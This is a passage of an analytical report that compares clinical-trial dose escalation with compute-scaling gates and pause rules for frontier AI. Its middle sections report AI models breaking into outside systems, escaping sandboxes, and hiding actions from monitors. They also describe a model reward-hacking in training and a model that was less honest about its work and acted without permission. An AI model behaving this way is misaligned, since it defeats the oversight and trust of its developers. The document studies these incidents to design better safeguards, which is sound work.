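| 5, 10, 15, 30% | 30.5% | 42.4% | – | – |
| 0, 25, 30, 45% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 4.6% | 12.4% |

The CRM found the right dose more often than the 3+3 design in all four cases. Some of that advantage comes from the choice of target, since the 3+3 tends to select doses with a DLT rate of around 20 percent and the simulation's target was 30 percent. But in the cases where some doses were too high, the CRM recommended one of them about two or three times as often as the 3+3 did. That may be acceptable for a cancer drug, because too low a dose can also lead to deaths. The parties to a compute scheme would probably care much more about the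 last two columns.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving eleven designs roughly the same target toxicity rate, 20 percent. The CRM, BOIN and overdose control were among the better designs. On two of the three dose-toxicity curves, however, a simple counting rule that enrolled patients in groups of five instead of three found the right dose as often as they did, though it needed more patients. Part of the newer designs' advantage is therefore that they can find the right dose with fewer patients.

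Comparisons between the newer designs are harder to interpret. *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs* (Zhou, Yuan and Nie, 2018) compared several of them, and BOIN's inventors submitted the results to the FDA. Gao and colleagues agreed that BOIN generally did well, but pointed out that such findings depend on the scenarios and measures researchers choose. That caution matters here because Yuan is one of BOIN's inventors.

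*BE-BOIN* presents a newer relative of BOIN that found the MTD in an average of 55.4 percent of simulated trials, compared with 52.0 percent for a similar design based on the CRM. The CRM version also gave an average of 3.9 more patients too high a dose. But when the highest dose was the right one, the CRM version found it 87 percent of the time and the BOIN version only 68 percent, because the CRM version escalated more aggressively.

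In completed trials with model-guided designs, an average of 39 percent of patients received the dose identified as the MTD, and 74 percent received that dose or one next to it. This shows that investigators can run such trials in practice and keep most patients near the dose they end up choosing, but real trials can't settle whether that dose was correct.

### What an average hides

Oron and Hoff object that these comparisons report averages over thousands of trials, whereas investigators run only one. They simulated 1,000 trials for each of six sets of true DLT rates, with 32 patients treated in pairs, and counted how many pairs received the right dose.

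In a scenario that suited the CRM, an average of about 8.5 of the 15 pairs after the first received the right dose. But in 14 percent of those trials, at most two pairs did. In another scenario, the trials started at the right dose, but about a fifth left it immediately and never returned.

Oron and Hoff then took a fixed set of simulated patients and changed only the order in which they joined the trial. The results varied about as much as before, so much of the spread comes from who happens to enrol first. The CRM gives each new patient the dose that looks best at the time. If the first few patients are unusually sensitive, the trial moves to a low dose and may stay there, collecting little of the evidence about higher doses that would correct the mistake.

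In these simulations, CRM trials that settled early on one dose were no more likely than the others to have found the right dose. About half of the trials had given the same dose to five pairs in a row by the eighth pair, and 80 to 90 percent had done so by the twelfth.

The starting assumptions also mattered greatly. When the highest of the six doses was the MTD, the CRM selected it 41 percent of the time if the investigators began with little preference between doses. If they strongly believed at the start that the MTD was in the lower half of the range, the CRM selected the highest dose only 7 percent of the time, even after 32 patients.

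Oron and Hoff prefer a simpler rule that raises the dose if neither of two patients has a DLT and lowers it otherwise. Across the six scenarios, it found the right dose in 45 to 63 percent of trials, compared with 29 to 68 percent for the CRM. Its results also varied less from one trial to the next. However, the rule keeps changing the dose, so it can't give most patients the best one even after finding it. Oron and Hoff acknowledge that only simulations, not a mathematical proof, support their claim about the CRM's variability.

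This objection is stronger for training compute than for drugs. If the CRM does better than the 3+3 design on average, cancer patients as a group gain from its use in hundreds of trials, even if some of those trials go badly. The parties to a compute scheme would escalate only once, with perhaps one model at each level. They should therefore look at the worst tenth of the simulated outcomes as well as the average.

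### Pooling evidence across training runs

The parties could use the CRM's main idea, that results at lower levels should affect the next decision, without copying the rest of the design. In the earlier example, the hacking scores were 2, 6 and 14 percent at three successive scales, and the threshold was 20 percent.

Statisticians usually fit a trend like this to the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which keeps the forecast between 0 and 100 percent. The three scores have log-odds of −3.89, −2.75 and −1.82. A straight line fitted to them rises by about 1.04 per step and reaches −0.74 at the next step, or a score of 32 percent. The parties should therefore expect a full step to put the next model well past the threshold.

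The developer could turn this forecast into a limit on the next step by capping the chance of overshoot, much as overdose control caps the chance of an overdose. Suppose each earlier step tripled training compute, and the errors in the developer's past forecasts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If the developer forecast 20 percent, the result would then usually fall between about 13 and 29 percent.

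| Increase in effective compute | Expected score | Chance of passing 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 32% | 90% |
| 2× | 24% | 70% |
| 1.5× | 20% | 49% |
| 1.05× | 15% | 24% |

If the parties capped the chance of passing the threshold at 25 percent, the next run could use only about 5 percent more effective compute than the last one, so in practice the developer would have to wait. If its forecasting errors were half as large, the same cap would allow an increase of about 25 percent. This gives the developer a reason to publish honest forecasts before each run. But it could also improve its record by forecasting models that are easy to predict, so the parties should count only forecasts for runs at new scales.

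These calculations work because test scores vary by degree, while a stopping event either happens or doesn't. Three scores are enough to show a trend, but three runs with no stopping event show almost nothing about how fast the risk is rising. The forecast still depends on the trend staying straight, and the parties would rely on it most at the scale where they have no data.

### Guesses with no failures behind them

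Oncologists base a skeleton on decades of experience with drug toxicity. There is no comparable record of serious harm from AI models at different scales, so the parties would have to guess the skeleton's probabilities, and a few good results would do little to correct those guesses.

Suppose experts are evenly split between two sets of guesses for the chance of serious harm at four successive scales: 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent, or 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. Before any run, the average estimate for the fourth scale is 24 percent. The chance that runs at the first three scales all avoid serious harm is 93 percent under the lower guesses and 68 percent under the higher ones. Three harmless runs should therefore shift the parties only slightly towards the lower guesses, and the estimate for the fourth scale falls to about 22 percent. Nearly all of that figure comes from the experts' original opinions.

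Maximum likelihood, the method used in the worked fit, doesn't solve this problem, because it needs at least one bad result and one good one. With no bad results, the best-fitting t is infinitely large and the estimated risk is zero at every scale, including scales nobody has tried. The rViscumin investigators dealt with this by raising the dose one patient at a time until the first DLT, and only then choosing a skeleton. A compute scheme could similarly scale up until the first mild warning sign, but scaling up until the first serious harm would be a poor way to learn about that risk.

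### When small runs drown out a warning

A developer can train many small models for the price of one large one, and nearly all of them will be harmless. If the parties fitted a one-parameter curve to every run, the small models' results could outweigh a failure at the frontier, much as the results from 16 patients at low doses outweighed two DLTs in the trial with 15 dose levels.

Suppose the prior guesses for the chance of a stopping event are 1 percent for small runs, 25 percent at the current scale and 40 percent at the next. A developer completes a hundred small runs without a stopping event and one run at the current scale with one. The best-fitting t is about 1.26, which puts the risk at the current scale at 17 percent, lower than the prior guess, and the risk at the next scale at 31 percent. The next scale is now closest to a target of 25 percent, so the CRM's basic rule would permit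 a larger run even though the run at the current scale had a stopping event.

A rule against moving up after a stopping event would prevent this mistake, but the estimates would still be far too low. The parties could also limit how much weight small runs carry, or use a curve with a second adjustable number so that results at small scales affect estimates at larger scales less. But more flexible curves need more data. In one of Brock's examples, two curves are fitted to the same five patients. The curve with one adjustable number gives an estimated DLT rate of about 33 percent at the highest dose, and the curve with two gives about 42 percent.

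The CRM can work with a badly shaped curve because investigators only need it to be accurate near the target, and they keep treating patients there until the estimate improves. But a compute gate requires an accurate forecast for a scale that nobody has tried, and there may be no second chance to correct it.

### A rule that heads for the target

Investigators using the CRM try to treat as many patients as possible at a dose where about a quarter of them will have a DLT. This is good for the patients, who get the strongest dose they can probably tolerate, and it produces the most evidence where the investigators need it. If the parties to a compute scheme applied the same rule to serious stopping events, they would try to train as many models as possible at a scale where about a quarter of them fail.

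Setting a very low target would not make the rule safe. With a target of 1 percent, BOIN's lower boundary is about 0.8 percent. A single run with no stopping event has an observed rate of zero, so the limit would go up after every such run. If the true chance of a stopping event were 10 percent at the current scale, the parties would still have a 90 percent chance of raising the limit after a run. BOIN's boundaries are meant for cohorts of patients, and no boundary can make one training run informative about a risk of 1 percent.

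The parties could apply these methods to capability scores and mild warning signs, which they can tolerate seeing repeatedly, and use a fixed rule for anything more serious. They should also let a panel overrule the estimate only to be more cautious. The leukaemia investigators used their judgement to reduce a twelvefold increase to sixfold, but those in the trial with 15 levels used theirs to skip two levels, and the next two patients both had DLTs.

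## Stopping, stepping down and restarting

A panel that overrules an estimate out of caution may want to stop a single run, keep the limit where it is, or end the escalation. In drug trials, these are separate decisions, and different people have the power to make them.

### Who can stop a drug trial

Doctors can stop treating one patient while the others continue. In the fialuridine trial, they took one man off the drug more than two weeks before halting the study. They can also stop giving the drug to a whole cohort. If they only stop escalating, patients on lower doses can continue treatment, and the doctors may still recommend one of those doses. Halting the trial ends treatment for everyone, at least temporarily.

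| Action | Who can usually order it | Counterpart in a compute scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Stop treating one patient | The doctor, or the patient by withdrawing | Stop one training job or one agent |
| Stop a cohort | The lead investigator or the sponsor | Stop all work with one model or one type of training |
| Stop escalating | The sponsor, usually following the protocol's rule or a safety committee's advice | Hold the limit while smaller runs continue |
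| Halt the trial | The sponsor, an ethics committee or the regulator | Stop all frontier training |

A safety committee usually advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision. Some protocols, however, give the committee a veto over each increase. The sponsor has a reason to continue, so the law limits its discretion. Under US rules, a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected studies within five working days. An ethics committee can also suspend its approval of a trial.

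The FDA can overrule the sponsor with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one. A partial hold might let current patients continue while barring new patients or higher doses. The agency normally tries to settle its concerns with the sponsor first, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can order a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

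To lift the hold, the sponsor must show that it has dealt with every problem the FDA listed. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, and the trial can't resume until the agency agrees that the problems are resolved and gives permission. This is stricter than the rule for a new drug, where a sponsor may begin its first trial if 30 days pass without an objection.

### The Rennes trial

The 2016 trial in Rennes, in which a volunteer died, showed what can happen when a trial stops too late. Biotrial, a contract research company, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Bial hoped it would relieve pain, among other uses.

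Volunteers had taken single doses from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. Others had taken a daily dose for ten days, which doubled with each cohort from 2.5 milligrams to 5, 10 and 20. None of the 84 people in these groups had a severe reaction. The next cohort was given 50 milligrams a day, two and a half times the previous dose. Six volunteers received the drug and two a placebo, all starting on 6 January.

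On 10 January, one of the six fell ill after his fifth dose and went to hospital that evening. The next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The man's condition worsened that day and Biotrial stopped the trial. He died on 17 January. Four of the other five also had neurological symptoms.

Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues (2016), who treated the volunteers, described four of the six in *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*. Three, including the man who died, had headaches, poor coordination, memory problems or reduced consciousness, and scans showed damage deep in the brain. Of the two survivors among these three, one still had memory problems afterwards and the other had trouble with coordination. The fourth volunteer never had symptoms.

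The French medicines agency asked a committee of experts to investigate. The committee criticised the last dose increase, which was larger than the earlier ones at a point when investigators would normally slow down. It also noted that much smaller doses, of around 5 milligrams, already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so the higher doses could add little of the intended effect but could still add other effects. A team led by researchers in Leiden later found that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that process fats in nerve cells.

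The total amount of drug may have mattered as well as the daily dose. By the fifth day, the man who fell ill had taken 250 milligrams. Volunteers in the previous cohort had taken 200 over ten days, the highest total anyone had received in repeated doses until then. Investigators who planned steps only by daily dose would have counted a 2.5-fold increase and overlooked the total.

Government inspectors faulted Biotrial for giving the sixth dose without first finding out enough about the sick man's condition. The company had also failed to tell the other volunteers about his illness, so they could not reconsider their consent. And it did not alert the regulator until 14 January, three days after it had stopped the trial.

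Nobody knows whether the sixth dose caused the other injuries, since the first man fell ill after five. But Biotrial could have delayed it by a day with little disruption. Under the European Medicines Agency's revised guideline of 2017, investigators should set stopping rules in advance and state whether each one means a pause or a permanent end. In a trial on healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused should be enough to stop dosing. A rule like that would probably have prevented the sixth dose if someone had been willing to suspect the drug on the first evening.

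### OpenAI's pause in August

AI companies made similar decisions this year, mostly without a published rule for when to stop or restart. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first blocked its frontier models in research clusters from any run that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case what could resume, as it explained on 18 August. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

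These measures roughly correspond to stopping a cohort and stopping escalation, because smaller runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI made the decisions itself. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's 2025 framework already said the company would halt further development of a model at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Astra turned out to be at that level for hacking. But the company wrote the safety and security requirements for restarting the large run while the run was on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, once those requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments four days later.

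OpenAI published some evidence that Astra behaved better than the model before it. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra.

A good result for one version did not guarantee a good result for the next. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new version was less honest with users about what it had done than the earlier Astra, and it more often went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI has not said whether it came from the restarted run.

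### Anthropic's paused environments

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose a pause this summer. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in tests run by other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more selective halt than OpenAI's. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, for several weeks.

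Anthropic paused some training to gain time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The new monitor for tests checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained closed pending manual review or a better monitor.

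This resembles a partial clinical hold, with a separate restart condition for each environment. Anthropic had taken a similar step in April, when it froze changes to its production environments for about a month because its staff could not check new ones fast enough. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Every repaired environment needed recertification before it could return to training.

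But human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. A restart condition can therefore fail if the check behind it is unreliable. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release safety tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as this summer's, so passing them again would have been a poor reason to restart. Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including one where the task has no permitted solution.

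### The September pause

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models. Under a rule introduced in August, if monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the individual job unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That rule could justify stopping the research model's run, but it did not require the much wider pause.

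During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs, cut the research systems off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all.

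The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Under a clinical hold, the regulator would have had to accept the repairs before work resumed.

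| Halt | Who decided | Did a published rule require it? | Condition for restarting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The company | Partly; its framework required a halt at the "critical" level, which OpenAI had not yet confirmed | New security and safety requirements, written during the halt | Largest run resumed on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | The company | Apparently not | Monitoring, stronger isolation and, for some environments, review by hand | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
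| OpenAI, September | The company | For the single run, but apparently not for the wider pause | Additional safeguards, tested by AI agents | Training resumed on 1 October |

All three halts ended within weeks, and none of the companies had to persuade anyone outside that it was ready to restart. They didn't necessarily restart too soon, and the September exercise found serious flaws that ordinary work might not have revealed. But outsiders can't judge whether a restart was justified without knowing what result would have kept the training on hold.

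### When a promise to pause gets in the way

In 2023 Anthropic, like OpenAI, promised to pause if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February, five months before the summer's incidents. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the careful developer would fall behind, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. A drug company that halts a trial may also lose to a competitor, but its halt doesn't make the competitor's drug more dangerous. AI companies can at least argue that their absence from the frontier would increase the risk from others.

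A critic would answer that frontier developers nearly always have a close competitor, so a promise with this exception would rarely bind anyone. Competition was also foreseeable, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, outsiders can't rely on it when judging whether the company's next run is safe.

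The events of the summer partly support both sides. Anthropic paused some of its training in August although its old promise was gone. OpenAI still had its commitment, but it began its summer pause before confirming that Astra had reached the "critical" level, and its September pause followed a security incident rather than a capability test. So companies will sometimes stop before a rule requires it. But these were short pauses after embarrassing incidents, and they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because of a worrying test score. OpenAI has since said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

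Anthropic's argument is weaker against a rule that applies to every company. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The parties to a compute scheme could provide one by keeping the compute limit where it is for all of them after a serious stopping event at any one company. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of reporting an incident. It would also give each company a reason to look for faults in the others, which might be useful if independent reviewers checked the accusations.

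(Not every delay comes from a safety incident. Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said that it had decided this independently of any incident, according to InfoCom. A public record of pauses should therefore give the reason for each one.)

### Setting the conditions for a restart

On 28 September, in the middle of its second pause, OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation during frontier training. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

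The proposal would make it easier to stop a training run than to continue it. A member of another team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI would also have a plan ready to pause every run that depended on a safety case if someone found a new problem that might undermine that case, such as a security flaw.

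Suppose three reviewers would each notice a fatal flaw in a safety case half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would notice it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But their judgments are probably not independent, because they work for the same company, read the same document and want the same product to succeed. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal would hold the head of research responsible for the run, and that person may also be one of the reviewers. This would be like giving a drug trial's lead investigator a seat on its safety board. The dissenting report should help, though its author works for the same company.

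The proposal gives auditors enough access to check the evidence, but the company keeps the veto. In November, OpenAI added that an internal advisory group may review its safety decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A compute scheme could keep all of this and add one outside reviewer with a veto over the restart. The company could still stop on its own authority at any time.

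OpenAI has also made it much quicker to stop a single job. A system called Control Room gives each research job an identity, and the software running the model needs the system's permission to generate each response. If someone stops the job, Control Room denies permission, and the model stops responding within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A monitoring model can also stop a job by itself. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, frontier research models stop until it works again. Every job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

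In Rennes, by contrast, dosing continued because nobody had decided to stop it. The parties could avoid this at a compute gate by making permission for each run expire unless reviewers renew it. A missing report or unanswered question would then hold up the next run, which would give the developer a strong reason to answer quickly.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The caps could rise as confidence in safety methods grows, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed each one. At the first cap, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

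OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and miss the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the caps. It is still the closest any leading developer has come to a gate that all companies must pass, and it addresses the August and September pauses' lack of a condition known in advance.

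The parties could follow the sequence of a clinical hold. When they stop a run, they would list the problems in writing within a fixed time. The developer would answer each one, and reviewers would test the repairs before deciding whether training could resume. Because the repaired method is new, training would restart at a scale that had already passed a gate and return to the larger run only after passing another.

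### What stepping down cannot undo

When the fimepinostat investigators cut the dose from 45 to 35 milligrams, later patients received less of the drug, and patients who had already taken 45 milligrams would clear it from their bodies. A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it, so about 3 percent is left after five half-lives (0.5⁵). The harm can outlast the drug, as it did for the volunteers in Rennes, but the exposure ends without anyone having to find and remove the drug.

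The body gradually clears a drug, but a trained model does not fade when the compute limit is lowered. If the parties lower the limit from 3×10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶ after a bad result, the model trained at 3×10²⁶ remains exactly as capable as before, and its developer can go on using it unless the scheme also forbids that.

A developer can step down more completely than a doctor, though, because it can return a model to an earlier state, which no doctor can do for a patient. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat on its training tasks. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it was earning rewards meant for honesty by piling on disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments that had produced it.

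This worked because Anthropic noticed the problem early and had kept a copy of the model from before it began. If the company had noticed after three months, going back would have meant discarding far more work, and it would have been tempted to patch the later model instead. Going back also does not remove copies of the weights that thieves have taken or the developer has published, and nobody can be sure of deleting them all.

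A fault in one model may also spread to others before anyone notices it, because developers use models to write training data for newer ones and to grade their answers. According to IT之家, OpenAI's September proposal would have developers keep records that let them find all such uses of a misaligned model and remove the effects where necessary. Even scrapping a release may leave most of the model in use. OpenAI, for example, hopes to build future models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. That may be safe if the fault came from later training, but the developer should have to show that it did.

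Training methods also remain available after the compute limit is lowered. If efficiency triples each year, cutting the limit to a third delays an equally strong model by only one year. Researchers who know which method produced a dangerous ability can't forget it, and some will take that knowledge to other employers.

Stepping down therefore has to include restrictions on the model that already exists. The parties could require its developer to disconnect it from the internet, limit who may use it, and stop using it to train or grade other models. Inspectors would need a list of every copy of the model and every later model it had influenced, and the developer would have to start keeping that list before the training run began.

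## Escalating when one failure cannot be reversed

Three patients in a row had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) on 45 milligrams of fimepinostat, so the investigators gave later patients a lower dose. The harm reached only those three patients, and they or their families had agreed to the risk.

Dose escalation depends on being able to continue after a failure, and that was possible even after the worst trials. TGN1412 and the drug in the Rennes trial harmed only people who had enrolled, and regulators tightened the rules for later trials.

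If a failure in a compute scheme could affect everyone and could not be reversed, for instance because people permanently lost control of an AI system, the same percentage risk would mean far more harm than in a clinical trial. In the National Cancer Institute's trials, a treatment-related death rate of 0.7 percent meant roughly one death for every five trials. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means an average of 80 million deaths.

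Unlike trial volunteers, the people exposed also couldn't withdraw. A parliament could vote to accept the risk, which would be better than a company deciding alone, but the people who voted against it would be just as exposed.

The parties would also learn nothing useful from the failure. A rule that stops escalation after the first dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) protects the next patient. If the first failure is irreversible, there is no next step to protect, so the parties have to judge the danger without having seen such a failure.

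Most AI failures can be recovered from. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was limited, and OpenAI could repair its systems and change how it trained later models. The parties can count such events much as doctors count dose-limiting toxicities, but they need a different approach for a failure that would end the scheme.

### Danger from advancing and danger from waiting

The hazard of a failure is the chance that it happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up. If H is the total over the whole escalation, the probability of at least one failure is

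P = 1 − e^(−H)

The total H and the probability of failure are nearly equal when H is small. An H of 0.05, for example, gives a probability of 4.9 percent. The gap widens as H grows because a failure can only happen once, so an H of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of hazard. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. State hazard is the danger that builds up each month a model exists, because each month of use gives it more chances to do harm.

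Drugs can cause harm quickly or after a delay. TGN1412 harmed people within hours of a single dose, and fialuridine only after weeks of treatment. Waiting longer before dosing the next person would have protected most of the TGN1412 volunteers, but it would not have helped the fialuridine patients if they had kept taking the drug.

### What a gate has to achieve

Suppose the parties want to raise training compute 100-fold, and every doubling carries a 2 percent step hazard. A 100-fold rise is 6.64 doublings, so

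H = 6.64 × 0.02 = 0.133, and P = 12.4 percent

The number of steps doesn't appear in this calculation. One hundredfold jump and seven careful doublings are equally dangerous if nobody learns or repairs anything on the way. (Smaller steps do reduce overshoot, but that helps only if people are still able to stop afterwards.)

Now suppose the work at each gate cuts all later hazard by a tenth. Evaluators might find a flaw in the training method, for example, or the developer might build a better monitor. With fourfold steps, the first step has a hazard of 0.04, the second 0.036, the third 0.032 and the short last one 0.009. The total is 0.118, which gives an 11.1 percent probability of failure. With doublings there are six gates instead of three, and the probability falls to 9.6 percent.

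Waiting at the gates is also dangerous. The lower half of the table adds a state hazard of 0.1 percent for each month that a new model exists, and assumes each step takes six months.

| Assumptions | Fourfold steps | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Step hazard only, nothing learned | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Step hazard only, each gate cuts later hazard by a tenth | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| State hazard added, nothing learned | 14.5% | 16.0% |
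| State hazard added, each gate cuts later hazard by a tenth | 12.9% | 12.4% |

If the parties learn nothing as they go, smaller steps make the escalation more dangerous, because they add a year and a half of exposure. Even with learning, doublings lose their advantage once the state hazard exceeds about 0.16 percent a month. The parties can lower the state hazard by restricting the newest model while they work, since most of that model's hazard comes from people using it.

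If the parties could do the work of all six gates before the first step, the repairs would protect every step, and the probability would be 6.8 percent instead of 9.6, ignoring state hazard. But some of that work may need the larger models, because a team can't study how a model evades its monitors until it has a model able to try.

If the parties had agreed to limit total risk to 1 percent, no schedule of doublings would meet that limit. The first doubling alone carries a 2 percent risk, and it comes before any of the gates that are supposed to make later steps safer. The parties would have to reduce the risk before they started.

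These calculations spread the danger evenly over the doublings, but it might be concentrated at a threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a quantity such as training compute that varies randomly near a critical value. The loss is zero unless the quantity exceeds that value, in which case the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. Perrier's main claim is that the chance of an extreme loss is then nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

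If that is right, a small overshoot is almost as bad as a large one, and the parties gain little by taking small steps near the threshold. But this holds only if the loss becomes enormous immediately past the threshold. In Perrier's example, the system's state moves away from safety gradually, as the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is the square of that deviation, it grows in proportion to the overshoot, and step size matters again. The paper is a short preprint with no data and can't show which case applies to AI, so a cautious designer would not count on small steps to make an irreversible failure milder.

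### Why the developer's confidence is not enough

The parties have to decide when to allow the next step, and the developer usually knows more about its model than they do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), two economists at MIT, study this problem in general terms in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They consider a firm developing a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The firm learns privately as it goes, and development can't be undone. The level of development could be the number of operations used to train a model.

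Even when the firm and the regulator hold the same belief about the danger, the firm wants to go further, perhaps because it keeps much of the gain while others bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how quickly, so she looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule achieves this. The firm pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing extra for further development up to a quota, which it may not exceed. Below the quota, the firm can stop if it gets bad news. The regulator doesn't need to see its reasons, because if a firm that is keener to continue than she is wants to stop, she would want it to stop too.

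The hard quota is there because of what they call weak optimism. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a technology is harmful, and a harmful one would cause a visible disaster at each step 20 percent of the time. After three steps without a disaster, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to

(0.3 × 0.8³) / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7) = 18 percent

If the firm is willing to continue whenever the chance is below 40 percent, it will continue with growing confidence. A regulator who would accept only 10 percent should still stop it, even though she agrees with the firm about the odds. A second theorem describes the worst way for a firm to learn under weaker rules, which is much like this example. Bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the firm willing to continue. With no regulation or a constant-rate tax, the regulator's losses can then grow without limit if she is sufficiently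 more risk-averse than the firm. A tax that rises steeply enough also prevents this, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

A third theorem shows that when the regulator also learns, the best quota is adaptive. It rises or falls with her own beliefs about safety, regardless of what the firm says it believes. In a compute scheme, that would mean basing increases in the limit on results that independent evaluators have obtained or checked, however confident the developer is.

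### A speed limit that adapts

In the 2024 model, the main way to learn about a technology is to develop it further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. Some side effects of a technology appear only after it has been in use for a while, as doctors in the fialuridine trial found. Waiting delays the benefits, but scaling up risks a failure that cannot be reversed.

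Their rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. The firm pays no tax at or below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap changes as the regulator learns from new tests or from the passage of time.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result over all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have, provided that the firm always discounts harm or overweights gains compared with society. Intuitively, a firm that moves at the limit does exactly what the regulator would have done. A firm that moves more slowly gives up gains that it values more than society does, to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. If that trade is worth making for the firm, it is worth at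 least as much to society, so the regulator is never worse off than if she had controlled the technology herself.

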